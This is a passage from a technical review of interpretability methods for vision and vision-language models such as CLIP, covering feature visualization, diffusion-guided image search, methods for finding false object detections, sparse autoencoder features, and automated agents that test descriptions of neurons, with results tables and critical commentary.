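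The researchers examined 50 neurons and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each interpretable, and 6% remained unexplained. The researchers used feature visualizations, top-activating images and the English words that activated each neuron most strongly when rendered as pictures, so these figures don't give a success rate for feature visualization alone. OpenAI published feature visualizations and top-activating images for every neuron in RN50x4 in an online catalogue called Microscope.

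An optimised image often shows only part of what activates a neuron. One neuron responded to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name, but its optimised image showed him as a baby in Mary's arms. For other neurons, the optimisation may mix several subjects into one incoherent image.

Goh and colleagues addressed this with faceted feature visualization, which steers the search towards a theme, or "facet", such as faces, logos or architecture:

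1. Collect photographs that fit the theme, along with ordinary photographs that don't.
2. Run them through the lower layers of the model and train a simple linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its weights, w, indicate which lower-layer activations go with the theme.
3. Search for an image that maximises f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) ).

In this formula, g(x) is the list of lower-layer activations, and f now stands for the rest of the path from those activations to the neuron. The gradient ∇f measures how much each lower-layer activation would raise the neuron's response, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term rewards activating the neuron. The second rewards features that fit the theme, weighted by how much they contribute to the neuron's response. Adding a theme reward without this weighting, wᵀg(x), gave much worse pictures.

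The researcher chooses the themes, so the face version of a neuron's picture shows what kind of face activates the neuron, not whether the neuron responds more strongly to faces than to buildings. The method needs real photographs to define each theme. Goh and colleagues took theirs from public collections such as SUN397, a set of pictures of places, so outsiders could do the same without CLIP's training images.

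Another part of the study would be harder for outsiders to repeat because it used a validation set from the same source as CLIP's training data. Feature visualization produces images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, so the researchers used this set to find out what causes weaker responses. For a neuron that responded to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images at different activation levels and sorted them by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. An optimised portrait of Trump would not reveal these weaker associations.

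The researchers found it difficult to make feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models and didn't know why. Even when it works, looking at neurons one at a time can miss a concept. OpenAI noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes even the neighbourhood, but couldn't find a "San Francisco" neuron. The information may be spread across many neurons as a direction in the model's activations. Prompt inversion can still target such a concept because it requires the concept's name rather than a particular neuron. Feature visualization complements it because it can be used on a neuron without first naming the concept.

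### Inverting a generative model

A generative vision-language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word-piece, rather than outputting a similarity score. In *MIMIC*, Jain and Stergiou (2025) search for an image that makes a chosen answer more probable. They tested the method on four models that combine an image encoder with a language model: LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Vicuna.

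The search starts with a 448 × 448 image of random noise and a question with two possible answers. For the target "tiger", the question asks what the image shows and offers "tiger" and "dog". The procedure then adjusts the pixels to reduce the sum of three quantities:

- the negative log-probability of the word "tiger" in the model's answer
- the difference between the image's statistics inside the image encoder and those of real tiger photographs
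- penalties for abrupt changes between pixels, extreme values and visible seams between the small patches into which the encoder divides the image

The first part is easier to satisfy because the question already contains the target word, and the image only has to look more like a tiger than a dog. Jain and Stergiou tried two other wordings and got similar pictures, for example with reflections in water for "dock". But all three wordings mention the target, so the results don't show how the model would answer an open question.

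The second part brings in outside images. For each layer l of the image encoder, MIMIC computes the mean μ_l and spread σ_l of the activations produced by real ImageNet photographs of the target. It then penalises the generated image for differing from them:

Σ_l ( ‖μ_l(image) − μ_l(photographs)‖² + ‖σ_l(image) − σ_l(photographs)‖² )

These statistics contain information about what tigers look like in photographs, though not a complete photograph. Some of that information can end up in the generated picture, even if the language model can answer "tiger" without it.

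The researchers measured how much each part helped, averaging over 1,000 targets. Their four scores included Fréchet inception distance (FID) and CLIPScore. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches its target, and higher is better. On these two scores, the results for LLaMA3-8B were:

| Parts included in the search | FID | CLIPScore |
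|---|---|---|
| probability of the answer | 421.63 | 21.84 |
| probability and photograph statistics | 317.45 | 26.58 |
| all parts | 178.42 | 29.43 |

The other three models improved in the same order. For LLaMA3-8B, CLIPScore rose by 7.59 points, 4.74 of which came from adding the statistics. A large part of the improvement therefore came from real photographs of the target, so the scores don't show how much visual knowledge the search extracted from the model.

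This matters most when a picture seems to reveal an association. For "rugby ball", MIMIC produced sports jerseys and shorts, and for "barn" it produced prairies. Jain and Stergiou interpret these as correlations that the models learned. They may be right, but photographs of rugby balls often include players, and the optimisation pushes the image towards the statistics of such photographs. The association could therefore come from ImageNet, the target model or both. Running the optimisation without those statistics would help to identify the source, though the resulting pictures may be too poor to interpret.

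Jain and Stergiou also replaced the real photographs with pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image generator, and saw no significant drop in quality. The method then needs no photographs of the target, but it relies on a generator that learned what a tiger looks like from its own training images. The earlier work on Gemma 3 avoided this reliance by using a hand-written prior.

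## Making images with a generator steered by the model

MIMIC used a generator only to supply comparison pictures. A generator can also draw the image itself while the target model steers it. The search then adjusts the generator's inputs instead of the pixels:

(z*, c*) = argmax f( G(z, c) )

G is a text-to-image generator with fixed weights, z is its random starting noise, c is the encoded prompt, and f is the activation in the target model, as before. At each step, the program computes how a small change to z or c would alter the picture and therefore the activation, then adjusts the inputs to raise the activation. The resulting picture is G(z*, c*), where z* and c* are the optimized inputs.

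### Why use a diffusion model

The search can return only images that the generator G can produce, so G acts as the image prior. A diffusion model trained on captioned web images can produce a wide range of realistic scenes. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses one, without a smoothness penalty, to make images for the classes and internal units of image classifiers.

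Pennisi and colleagues compared the diffusion method with a 2016 method that used an older type of generator. For the class "bee" in a classifier called CaffeNet, the older generator drew bees, but the diffusion model drew flowers. For "dog sled", the diffusion model drew dogs, snow and trees, but no sled. Pennisi and colleagues argue that the older generator could draw only the kinds of picture it was trained on, which hid the classifier's reliance on flowers. This is plausible, but the classifier may respond to both bees and flowers, with each method finding one of them.

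The main disadvantage is the computation and memory required. A diffusion model makes an image in many denoising steps, and computing a gradient requires working backward through all of them. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) recomputes the intermediate results when needed because they don't fit in a graphics card's memory. Later methods use generators adapted to work in fewer steps. DiffExplainer uses fewer than ten, DEXTER uses four, and DASH, which looks for false detections in generative models, uses one.

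### Optimising noise, embeddings or words

A researcher could write prompts by hand and see which pictures activate a neuron, but as Augustin and colleagues point out, someone who doesn't know which concept activates the neuron can't put it in the prompt. Optimising the generator's inputs avoids this problem, and the researcher can choose which inputs to optimise.

| What the search adjusts | Methods | Result | Main drawback |
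|---|---|---|---|
| starting noise and encoded prompt | DiG-IN, DASH | one picture per search | no description in words |
| embedding of a word in the prompt | DiffExplainer | a prompt that gives many pictures | the embedding usually matches no real word |
| choice of words | DEXTER | readable words and many pictures | a few words have to express the concept |

DiG-IN gives the search the most freedom, even allowing a different encoded prompt at each denoising step. Augustin and colleagues used it to find images on which two classifiers disagree. One was a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, which chose among the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the other was ConvNeXt, a classifier trained on ImageNet. For a class y, the search maximised

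p_CLIP(y | x) − p_ConvNeXt(y | x)

Maximising the first term alone would tend to produce a typical example of the class. Subtracting the second term steers the search towards images that only CLIP assigns to that class.

The search started from "a photograph of a waffle iron" and produced an image of a waffle, which CLIP labelled as a "waffle iron". CLIP also labelled a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon", a stone bridge as a "steel arch bridge", and the words "space bar" against a starry background as a "space bar". The researchers then found similar real images in LAION-5B, and CLIP made the same errors on them.

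These examples fit the earlier finding that CLIP often ignores how the words in a phrase relate. The waffle is weak evidence, though, because ImageNet has no class for plain waffles and "waffle iron" may have been the closest name available. The bridge is better evidence because ImageNet does have a suitable class, "viaduct". CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge", so the error also occurs in photographs that nobody selected to show it.

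DiffExplainer optimises the embedding of one or more words in the prompt, known as a soft prompt. If the noise stayed the same throughout, the search could find an embedding that worked only with that noise. DiffExplainer therefore draws new noise z at every step and looks for the embedding t with the highest average activation:

t* = argmax E_z[ f( G(z, t) ) ]

The researcher can then generate as many different pictures as needed from the same t*. Putting fixed words before t*, such as "a texture of" or "a shape of", directs the search to one aspect of a class.

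Pennisi and colleagues asked 100 computer science students to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely generated pictures resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. DiffExplainer's pictures averaged 3.08, and pictures made by altering pixels averaged 2.40. In some runs, depending on its random start, the search got stuck and produced unclear pictures.

An optimised embedding can't be translated directly into words. Pennisi and colleagues also tried restricting the search to a single real word. For "bee", they reported the prompt "a picture of flower cluster". DEXTER, by a team with some of the same members, develops this idea further.

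### How DEXTER searches for words

DEXTER looks for a prompt made of ordinary words whose pictures strongly activate a classifier's class or internal unit. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___". Most prompts have five or six blanks.
2. The program puts a soft prompt of 768 adjustable numbers in front of the sentence. The search changes only these numbers.
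3. BERT, the language model, gives every entry in its vocabulary of 30,522 a score for each blank.
4. A procedure called Gumbel-softmax uses the scores to choose one word per blank.
5. A translation matrix finds the corresponding entries in CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408.
6. CLIP's text encoder encodes the completed sentence, and Stable Diffusion draws a picture from it.
7. The classifier processes the picture, and the program computes an activation loss from its response.
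8. The program adds an auxiliary word loss, computes how each of the 768 numbers affects the total, and adjusts them to reduce it.

The program then returns to step 3. Carnemolla and colleagues ran 1,000 to 5,000 rounds, depending on the task, with one picture per round.

Without the soft prompt, BERT would fill the blanks with words that are common in such sentences. The soft prompt changes BERT's context, making other words more likely. Carnemolla and colleagues also tried soft prompts 3, 5 and 10 times as long, but these gave worse results on the eight classes they tested.

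Choosing a word is difficult to optimise because a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Gumbel-softmax replaces the choice with a smooth approximation. If l_j is BERT's score for word j and g_j is a random number drawn from what is called a Gumbel distribution, the weight of word j is

y_j = exp((l_j + g_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp((l_k + g_k)/τ)

The program uses the word with the largest weight to draw the picture but computes the gradient from the smooth weights. The random numbers make it try different words, with higher-scoring words chosen more often. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour the top word, and DEXTER sets it to 1.

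The translation matrix is needed because BERT and CLIP have different vocabularies. Each BERT entry has a row with a single 1 in the column of the matching CLIP entry. If CLIP has no match, the row is all zeros. Choosing a word with no match gives the text encoder a meaningless input, so the search ends up avoiding such words.

The activation loss is −n for an internal unit with activation n, and −log n for a class to which the classifier assigns probability n. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

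This loss alone didn't work well. Its gradient has to pass through the classifier, Stable Diffusion, CLIP's text encoder and BERT, and was often too small to change the soft prompt much. The gradient of the auxiliary word loss takes a shorter path. For each blank, the program records a pseudo-label, the word whose pictures have had the lowest average activation loss so far. It then adds −log s to the total loss, where s is the probability that BERT assigns to that word. Reducing this term makes BERT more likely to choose the word again.

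Averaging keeps one lucky picture from making a frequently tried word the pseudo-label. It protects less against a word that has appeared only once, since its average is just that one result. A poor early choice could therefore hold the search back, but the search can recover. In one run for the class "patio", the pseudo-label began as "head" and "book", then moved through "tree", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio".

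### How well DEXTER's prompts work

Carnemolla and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt on 30 ImageNet classes, using a version of the ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist small pixel changes. They generated 100 pictures per class with each kind of prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. For half the classes, people had judged the classifier's five most important internal units to be "core", meaning they respond to the object itself, and for the rest they had judged all five to be "spurious", meaning they respond to something else, such as the background.

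| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEXTER | 63.0 ± 31.2 | 87.9 ± 15.1 | 75.4 ± 23.2 |
| class name alone | 43.1 ± 38.9 | 86.4 ± 23.8 | 64.7 ± 31.3 |
| ChatGPT's description of the class | 41.2 ± 40.8 | 78.5 ± 34.0 | 59.9 ± 37.4 |
| captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 ± 41.1 | 47.7 ± 44.8 | 39.8 ± 42.9 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations between classes. Those in the last column are averages of the two groups' standard deviations, so they understate the variation across all 30 classes. The standard deviation across all 30, calculated from the group figures, is about 27 for DEXTER and 39 for the class name. Some prompts worked for all 100 pictures and others for only about 20.

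Almost all of DEXTER's advantage over using the class name as the prompt comes from the spurious classes, where it scores 20 points higher. In the core classes, the difference is less than 2 points. This makes sense, since a picture of a lion is already a good way to activate "lion", but if a classifier recognises snorkels partly by their surroundings, the picture may need to include those too. However, the classes vary so much that the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 13 points if we treat the two sets of scores as independent. Comparing the prompts class by class would estimate the gap more precisely.

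DiffExplainer's low score should also be interpreted cautiously, because the test used the method's captions instead of the embeddings it had optimised. A caption may leave out whatever made an embedding effective.

Adding the auxiliary loss raised the mean score from 11.8 to 75.4 with several blanks, and from 23.7 to 43.9 with a single blank.

Another test gives better evidence that DEXTER finds things the classifier uses. DEXTER also has a vision-language model write a report on each class from the generated pictures. The researchers took the most important visual cue from each report and added it to the class name in the prompt. The mean score rose from 64.7 to 81.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 25 points for the increase. Twenty classes improved, seven stayed at 100 and three got worse. The largest fall was 17 points, for "rifle" with the cue "individuals in dark clothing".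 Longer prompts alone probably don't explain the improvement, because ChatGPT's descriptions scored slightly lower than the class name alone.

Finding a prompt takes about ten minutes per class on powerful graphics cards, so all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about a week. Generating 100 pictures and a report then takes about 15 seconds.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER only on image classifiers and left multimodal models to future work. The activation loss for internal units could be applied to a unit in CLIP with no other change to the procedure. However, CLIP has no fixed list of classes and its units may respond to several unrelated things, so the scores above may not hold for CLIP.

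### How DASH finds objects that aren't there

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), by the researchers who developed DiG-IN, applies a steered generator to generative vision-language models. It looks for images where a model answers "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" although there is no leopard. It then checks whether similar real photographs cause the same mistake.

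For each object, a language model first writes 50 prompts for scenes that might mislead the target model without showing the object. Stable Diffusion XL turns each prompt into a picture, and the search adjusts the starting noise and encoded prompt to reduce the following loss:

−log p_model("Yes" | image, question) − log( 1 − p_detector(object | image) )

The first term of the loss falls as the target model becomes more likely to answer "yes". The generator could lower this term just by drawing a leopard, so the second term penalises pictures in which OWLv2, a separate object detector, finds one. The search takes 25 steps, or about a minute per picture, and keeps the picture with the lowest loss.

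The pictures then serve as queries in a search for real photographs:

1. For each of the 50 pictures, the program retrieves the 20 most similar images from Re-LAION-5B, using CLIP embeddings to measure similarity. This gives 1,000 images per object.
2. It discards images in which the detector finds the object, and those for which the target model answers "no".
3. For each remaining image, it retrieves 50 more similar ones, leaves out near-duplicates, and applies the same two tests.
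4. It groups the images that pass into clusters of similar scenes.

A single false "yes" could be a fluke, but a whole cluster suggests that the model associates something in the scene with the object.

Augustin and colleagues applied DASH to three models and 380 objects. They ran both the version with optimised pictures, called DASH-OPT, and a simpler one, DASH-LLM, which skips the generator and uses the 50 written prompts as search queries.

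| Target model | DASH-LLM: images | DASH-LLM: clusters | DASH-OPT: images | DASH-OPT: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 1,892 | 221,700 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 162,400 | 3,632 | 252,000 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 78,500 | 2,001 | 133,800 | 3,229 |

Together, the two versions found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. DASH-OPT found 1.6 to 2.2 times as many images as DASH-LLM, but it differs in two ways, because it searches with pictures instead of text and optimises those pictures for the target model. Searching with unoptimised pictures would show how much the steering contributes.

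Some clusters contain scenes far from the original prompts, which is evidence that the steering matters. One prompt for "leopard" described cracks in a rock, but optimisation produced a picture of beads, and PaliGemma also reported leopards in real photographs of beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest that this may be because leopard-patterned beads exist, although the beads in these photographs had no such pattern. For "dam" with LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna, DASH-LLM found clusters of natural waterfalls and other water, while DASH-OPT also found cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet.

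Some associations are easier to explain. PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in photographs of mountains. Augustin and colleagues suggest that place names such as Ptarmigan Peak in Colorado may have led the model to link the word with mountains in general, since the mountains in the photographs have other names. LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna reported beehives in portraits of women, perhaps because "beehive" is also a hairstyle. Both explanations are guesses, because DASH doesn't examine the training data.

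The detector sometimes misses an object that is there. The researchers checked 10 DASH-OPT images for each object with PaliGemma, 3,800 in total, and found the object in 5.2%. Another 7.8% were ambiguous, such as a close-up of a flat surface that might be a coffee table. Even if every ambiguous image contained the object, 87% of the images would be false detections.

The wording of the question also mattered, especially for PaliGemma. When the researchers asked the question in 11 other ways, the two LLaVA-NeXT models still answered "yes" about 80% of the time. PaliGemma averaged 72%, but fell to 31% for "Is OBJ in the image?" (OBJ stands for the object's name), which is similar to a question it had been trained on. A false "yes" doesn't always mean that the model represents the object as present, since it can answer correctly about the same image when the question is worded differently.

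The photographs also misled other models, but at very different rates. On average, they drew a false "yes" 60% of the time from a model with CLIP as its image encoder, 43% from an otherwise identical model with SigLIP, a similar encoder, and 11% from Llama 3.2-VL. Part of the difference comes from how readily a model answers "yes". The CLIP version also more often recognised objects that were present, in 83% of cases compared with 77% for the SigLIP version.

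DASH needs no images from the target model's training set, but it does need a very large substitute dataset, Re-LAION-5B. If that dataset contains too few similar photographs, DASH can't confirm an error it found with a generated image.

### Picturing features from a sparse autoencoder

The methods so far start with a class, an object or a unit in the target model. A sparse autoencoder can provide a list of candidate concepts without anyone naming them first. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an embedding v as a sum of a few active features out of many:

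v ≈ b + Σ_j a_j d_j

b is a fixed starting point, d_j is the direction of feature j in the embedding, and a_j is how active that feature is. For any one image, most a_j are zero. Training adjusts the directions to reproduce the embeddings as closely as possible while keeping few features active. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept, such as fog or a striped pattern.

A generator that accepts CLIP image embeddings can turn such a feature into a picture:

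1. Choose a starting embedding, for example that of an ordinary photograph.
2. Add the feature's direction to it: v′ = v + α d_j, where α sets the strength.
3. Give v′ to the generator in place of an encoded prompt.
4. Generate pictures from v and v′ with the same starting noise, and compare them.

If fog appears only in the second picture, and this happens with several photographs, the feature probably represents fog. The generator doesn't need gradients from CLIP or a separate search for each feature.

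Suitable generators already exist. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) describes a diffusion model trained to turn CLIP's image embeddings back into pictures. The paper notes that encoding and then decoding a photograph shows which features CLIP recognises or ignores. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) uses an add-on called IP-Adapter to feed CLIP embeddings into an unmodified Stable Diffusion model. Either generator must accept embeddings from the same version of CLIP as the autoencoder, because the numbers in an embedding mean different things in different versions.

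In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used the Kandinsky 2.2 image generator to visualize what individual attention heads contribute in a large CLIP image encoder. Their technique is similar to one in earlier work they cite, which visualized autoencoder features by this kind of steering. They replaced a head's output on random noise, x*, with x* + α(x − x*), where x is the head's output on a real photograph. They set α to 100 because low values gave noisy pictures and values above 10 gave stable ones. Such a large value may also push the embedding outside the range of ordinary images.

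To check the pictures, Takatsuki and colleagues pasted objects such as a flower onto photographs. A vision-language model identified the heads whose pictures mainly showed the flower, and the researchers switched those heads off. CLIP's embedding moved back towards that of the original photograph, and further than when they switched off the same number of other heads. This is evidence that the pictures show what the heads do, although the main tests used only eight ImageNet photographs. The researchers warn that the generator can add details of its own. One could test an autoencoder feature the same way, by setting it to zero and checking whether CLIP's response to the concept weakens.

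A generator can also produce a convincing picture that doesn't match the embedding it received. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) reports that a generator trained to turn ResNet-50 classifier embeddings into images made plausible pictures whose embeddings were far from the requested ones. A simple check for an autoencoder feature is to run the finished picture through CLIP and the autoencoder. If the feature isn't active, the picture is poor evidence of what the feature represents.

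Shirahama and colleagues instead correct the picture while Stable Diffusion is generating it. At each denoising step, their program estimates the finished picture, computes its embedding, and measures the squared distance to the target embedding. The program then uses the gradient of this distance to adjust the next step. The first few steps determine the layout, so the program repeats each of the first five steps 1,000 times and each later step eight times. This method requires gradients from the target model and much more computation, but it doesn't require training a new generator for each version of CLIP. They tested it on the embeddings of 200 real photographs. Some results lacked important content, such as a rocking chair that was one of the main objects in the original photograph.

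Training a sparse autoencoder also requires embeddings of real images, usually millions of them. The images can come from a substitute dataset, so a researcher doesn't need CLIP's own training images. But if a concept is missing from the substitute, the autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for it, and the generator can't make images for a feature the autoencoder hasn't learned.

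## Testing a proposed concept with images made to order

A picture that strongly activates a unit usually contains several things that could explain the response. If a search produces a foggy road, the unit may respond to fog, roads or grey light. To find out which, a researcher can propose one of them and generate images that would show if the proposal is wrong:

1. State the concept as a prediction, such as "this unit responds more strongly to scenes with fog than to scenes without it".
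2. Generate images with the concept and vary everything else: fog over a harbour, in a forest, on a football pitch.
3. Generate or collect control images without the concept.
4. Run both sets through the target model and record its response to each image.
5. Compare the two sets of responses.

The controls determine which other explanations the test can rule out. If every foggy image shows a landscape and the controls are portraits, a unit that responds to landscapes will appear to respond to fog. Using the same landscapes without fog as controls would reveal the mistake, because the unit would respond to them too.

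The target model isn't used to make the images, so the test needs no gradients, only outputs that include a score for each image. If a commercial model returns only text, a researcher can ask "Is there fog in this image?" and count how often it answers "yes", though this tests the model's answers rather than a unit inside it.

### Scoring a description with CoSy

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) turns this test into a score for a unit's description. The method inserts the description into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of fog", and a text-to-image generator draws 50 pictures from it. The controls are real photographs of many different subjects, usually from ImageNet's validation set. Let a stand for the unit's activation on each of n control photographs, and b for its activation on each of m generated images. CoSy computes two scores:

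AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (n × m)

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / s

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image does. It equals 1 if this always happens and about 0.5 if the description is no better than a random one. MAD, the mean activation difference, is the mean activation on generated images minus the mean on control images, divided by s, the standard deviation of the control activations.

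Suppose the proposed description is "fog" and the activations are as follows (the numbers are invented):

- control photographs: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
- generated images of fog: 3.5, 6, 7, 9.5

These make 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. The fog image at 3.5 scores above three controls, and the other three fog images score above all five, so the AUC is (3 + 15)/20 = 0.9. The means are 6.5 and 3, and s is about 1.58, so the MAD is 3.5/1.58, or about 2.2. If the strongest response were 29.5 instead of 9.5, the AUC would still be 0.9, but the MAD would rise to 5.4. A large MAD can therefore come from a single image, while the AUC measures how consistently the unit responds.

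Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on the output units of four image classifiers, where the class name is the correct description. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. They then scored descriptions of internal units in six models, none of them CLIP. INVERT, which picks from a dataset's labels, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96 depending on the model, but it has an advantage on this score because it chooses labels by maximising AUC. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to pick from a long word list, averaged between 0.78 and 0.95. MILAN, a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of image regions, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65.

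MILAN's descriptions included "white areas" and "nothing", which are hard to draw. A low score can therefore mean that the description is wrong or that the generator failed to illustrate it. Looking at the generated pictures is a quick way to tell which.

CoSy compares generated images with real photographs, which could be a problem for CLIP because a unit might respond to the generator's style whatever the picture shows. Asperti's work on paintings found that CLIP's embeddings largely separate AI-generated images from human-made ones. In the classifiers that Kopf and colleagues checked, though, class units responded only slightly more to generated images of their class than to photographs of it. For CLIP, a simple precaution is to make the control images with the same generator as the test images.

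A high CoSy score also doesn't mean that a description is complete. If a unit responds to every kind of bus, the description "school bus" will score well, because all the generated images activate the unit and few of the controls contain a bus. To find this error, a researcher has to test images that the description excludes, such as double-deckers and minibuses.

### Agents that design their own tests

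CoSy scores a description that already exists. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built an agent called MAIA that also proposes descriptions and revises them. It consists of GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, and a set of tools that the model operates by writing short Python programs. A typical run goes like this:

1. MAIA retrieves the 15 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that most activate the unit.
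2. It lists several hypotheses about what they have in common.
3. It writes prompts for Stable Diffusion, or instructions for an image editor called InstructPix2Pix, to test the hypotheses.
4. It receives the unit's activation on each new image, with the most activating region highlighted.
5. It updates the list and runs more tests, then outputs a description and a short label.

In one experiment, MAIA generated images of a pet in a bow tie and a child in a bow tie, which help show whether a unit responds to the tie or to its wearer. In another, it added antelope horns to a horse, a combination that a photograph collection is unlikely to contain.

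Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to label 100 neurons in a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. To test each label, they had a language model write prompts for images that should activate the neuron if the label was right, and for unrelated images. They pooled the prompts written for the labels from MAIA, MILAN and human experts. For each label, another language model then chose the seven prompts that fitted best and the seven that fitted worst, and DALL-E 3 drew the images. Pooling helps to reveal incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its label is only "trains", some of the images chosen as the worst fit may show dogs and activate it.

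The table shows the average activations on matching and unrelated images for neurons in the first and last of four groups of layers. The experts used the same tools as MAIA but labelled only a quarter of the neurons.

| Source of the labels | First group: matching / unrelated | Last group: matching / unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 1.92 / 2.16 | 3.56 / 1.30 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 2.34 / 1.82 | 4.75 / 1.36 |
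| MAIA | 2.10 / 2.07 | 4.90 / 1.39 |
| human experts | 1.65 / 2.15 | 4.92 / 1.29 |

In the last group, MAIA's labels predicted activations about as well as the experts' did. CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, came close in that group and did better than MAIA in the first. On this measure, MAIA's experiments therefore gave it little advantage in accuracy over CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect may have an advantage here, since it uses CLIP to name CLIP's own neurons.

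Rott Shaham and colleagues also compared different sources of images on the neurons the experts had labelled. With only ImageNet photographs, MAIA's labels for CLIP neurons gave average activations of 2.34 on matching images and 1.90 on unrelated ones. With Stable Diffusion the averages were 3.62 and 1.75, and with DALL-E 3 they were 4.34 and 1.90. Generated images helped, but DALL-E 3 also generated the test images, so its higher score may partly come from using the same generator for both. Across the models they studied, combining photographs with generated images worked better than using either alone.

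The descriptions also helped people make predictions about real photographs. Participants read a description of a neuron and picked which of four sets of ImageNet photographs activated it strongly, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time. For CLIP neurons, they chose correctly 65% of the time with MAIA's descriptions, 57% with MILAN's and 70% with the experts'.

MAIA sometimes stopped testing too early. In one case it generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more than any of the photographs, then gave the neuron a label specific to that image without testing alternatives. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias and recommend human supervision.

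### A second check on the agent's conclusion

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, a successor to MAIA designed to find which attributes a model relies on to recognise something. SAIA tests its conclusions on new images before accepting them. For instance, it might propose that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms. A separate language model then writes ten prompts for teachers in classrooms and ten for teachers elsewhere, and an image generator produces the pictures. If the target model's average scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA receives the images and scores and starts another round of tests. It usually stops after two to four rounds, and the maximum of ten costs about $3.

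SAIA needs only a score for each image. For CLIP, Li and colleagues used the cosine similarity between the image and a prompt such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognize teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognize scientists. The researchers then selected real photographs with and without each attribute and checked SAIA's findings on them.

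| Concept | Generated images: with / without the attribute | Photographs: with / without the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |

All three differences have the same direction in photographs but are smaller. The gap for teachers falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the gap for wine glasses from 0.06 to 0.01. The generated images revealed a real tendency in each case but overstated its size.

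The classroom result also has a fairly innocent explanation. A person in a park may not look like a teacher, even if the prompt called them one, so a lower score could mean that CLIP needs some visible sign of the profession, as a human viewer would. Li and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether a dependence is harmful.

The test of SAIA used 130 artificial models, each built to depend on a known attribute. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when that attribute is missing. A bird detector, for example, might give low scores to birds away from beaches. When the score depended strongly on the attribute, a language-model judge preferred SAIA's description to those of rival methods about 60% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance.

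The researchers also tested the effect of bias in the image generator. They used a tie detector that gave higher scores to ties worn by men, and changed "a person" in SAIA's prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in different proportions. SAIA found the detector's dependence on gender every time, but took more rounds when most of the images showed men. This is expected, because testing for an effect of gender requires images of both men and women. The unmodified generator had the same problem, since it almost always drew a man for "a person wearing a tie".

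*AnyBottle* (2026) reuses MAIA to label individual visual concepts, including sparse autoencoder features. Its agent also generates and edits images, and the program prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds. One version of the instructions is short enough for a language model running on the researcher's own computer. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues found that the freely available LLaVA-NeXT often wrote code that didn't run, so they relied on GPT-4V.

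### Building a concept vector from generated images

The tests so far assume that the researcher has a unit to measure. Some concepts have no neuron of their own, as OpenAI found when it looked for "San Francisco" in CLIP. A researcher can then construct a concept vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that separates images showing the concept from other images:

1. Generate one set of images with the concept and a similar set without it.
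2. Run them through the target model and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, z, for each image.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its weights form the concept vector v.
4. Measure the concept in a new image as v · z, and count it as present if the result is above a threshold τ.
5. Test the vector on images that the classifier didn't learn from.

A simpler version of step 3 subtracts one average from the other:

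v = (mean of z with the concept) − (mean of z without it)

If striped fabrics average (5, 2) and plain fabrics average (1, 2), the vector is the difference, (4, 0), so the measure of stripes depends only on the first number.

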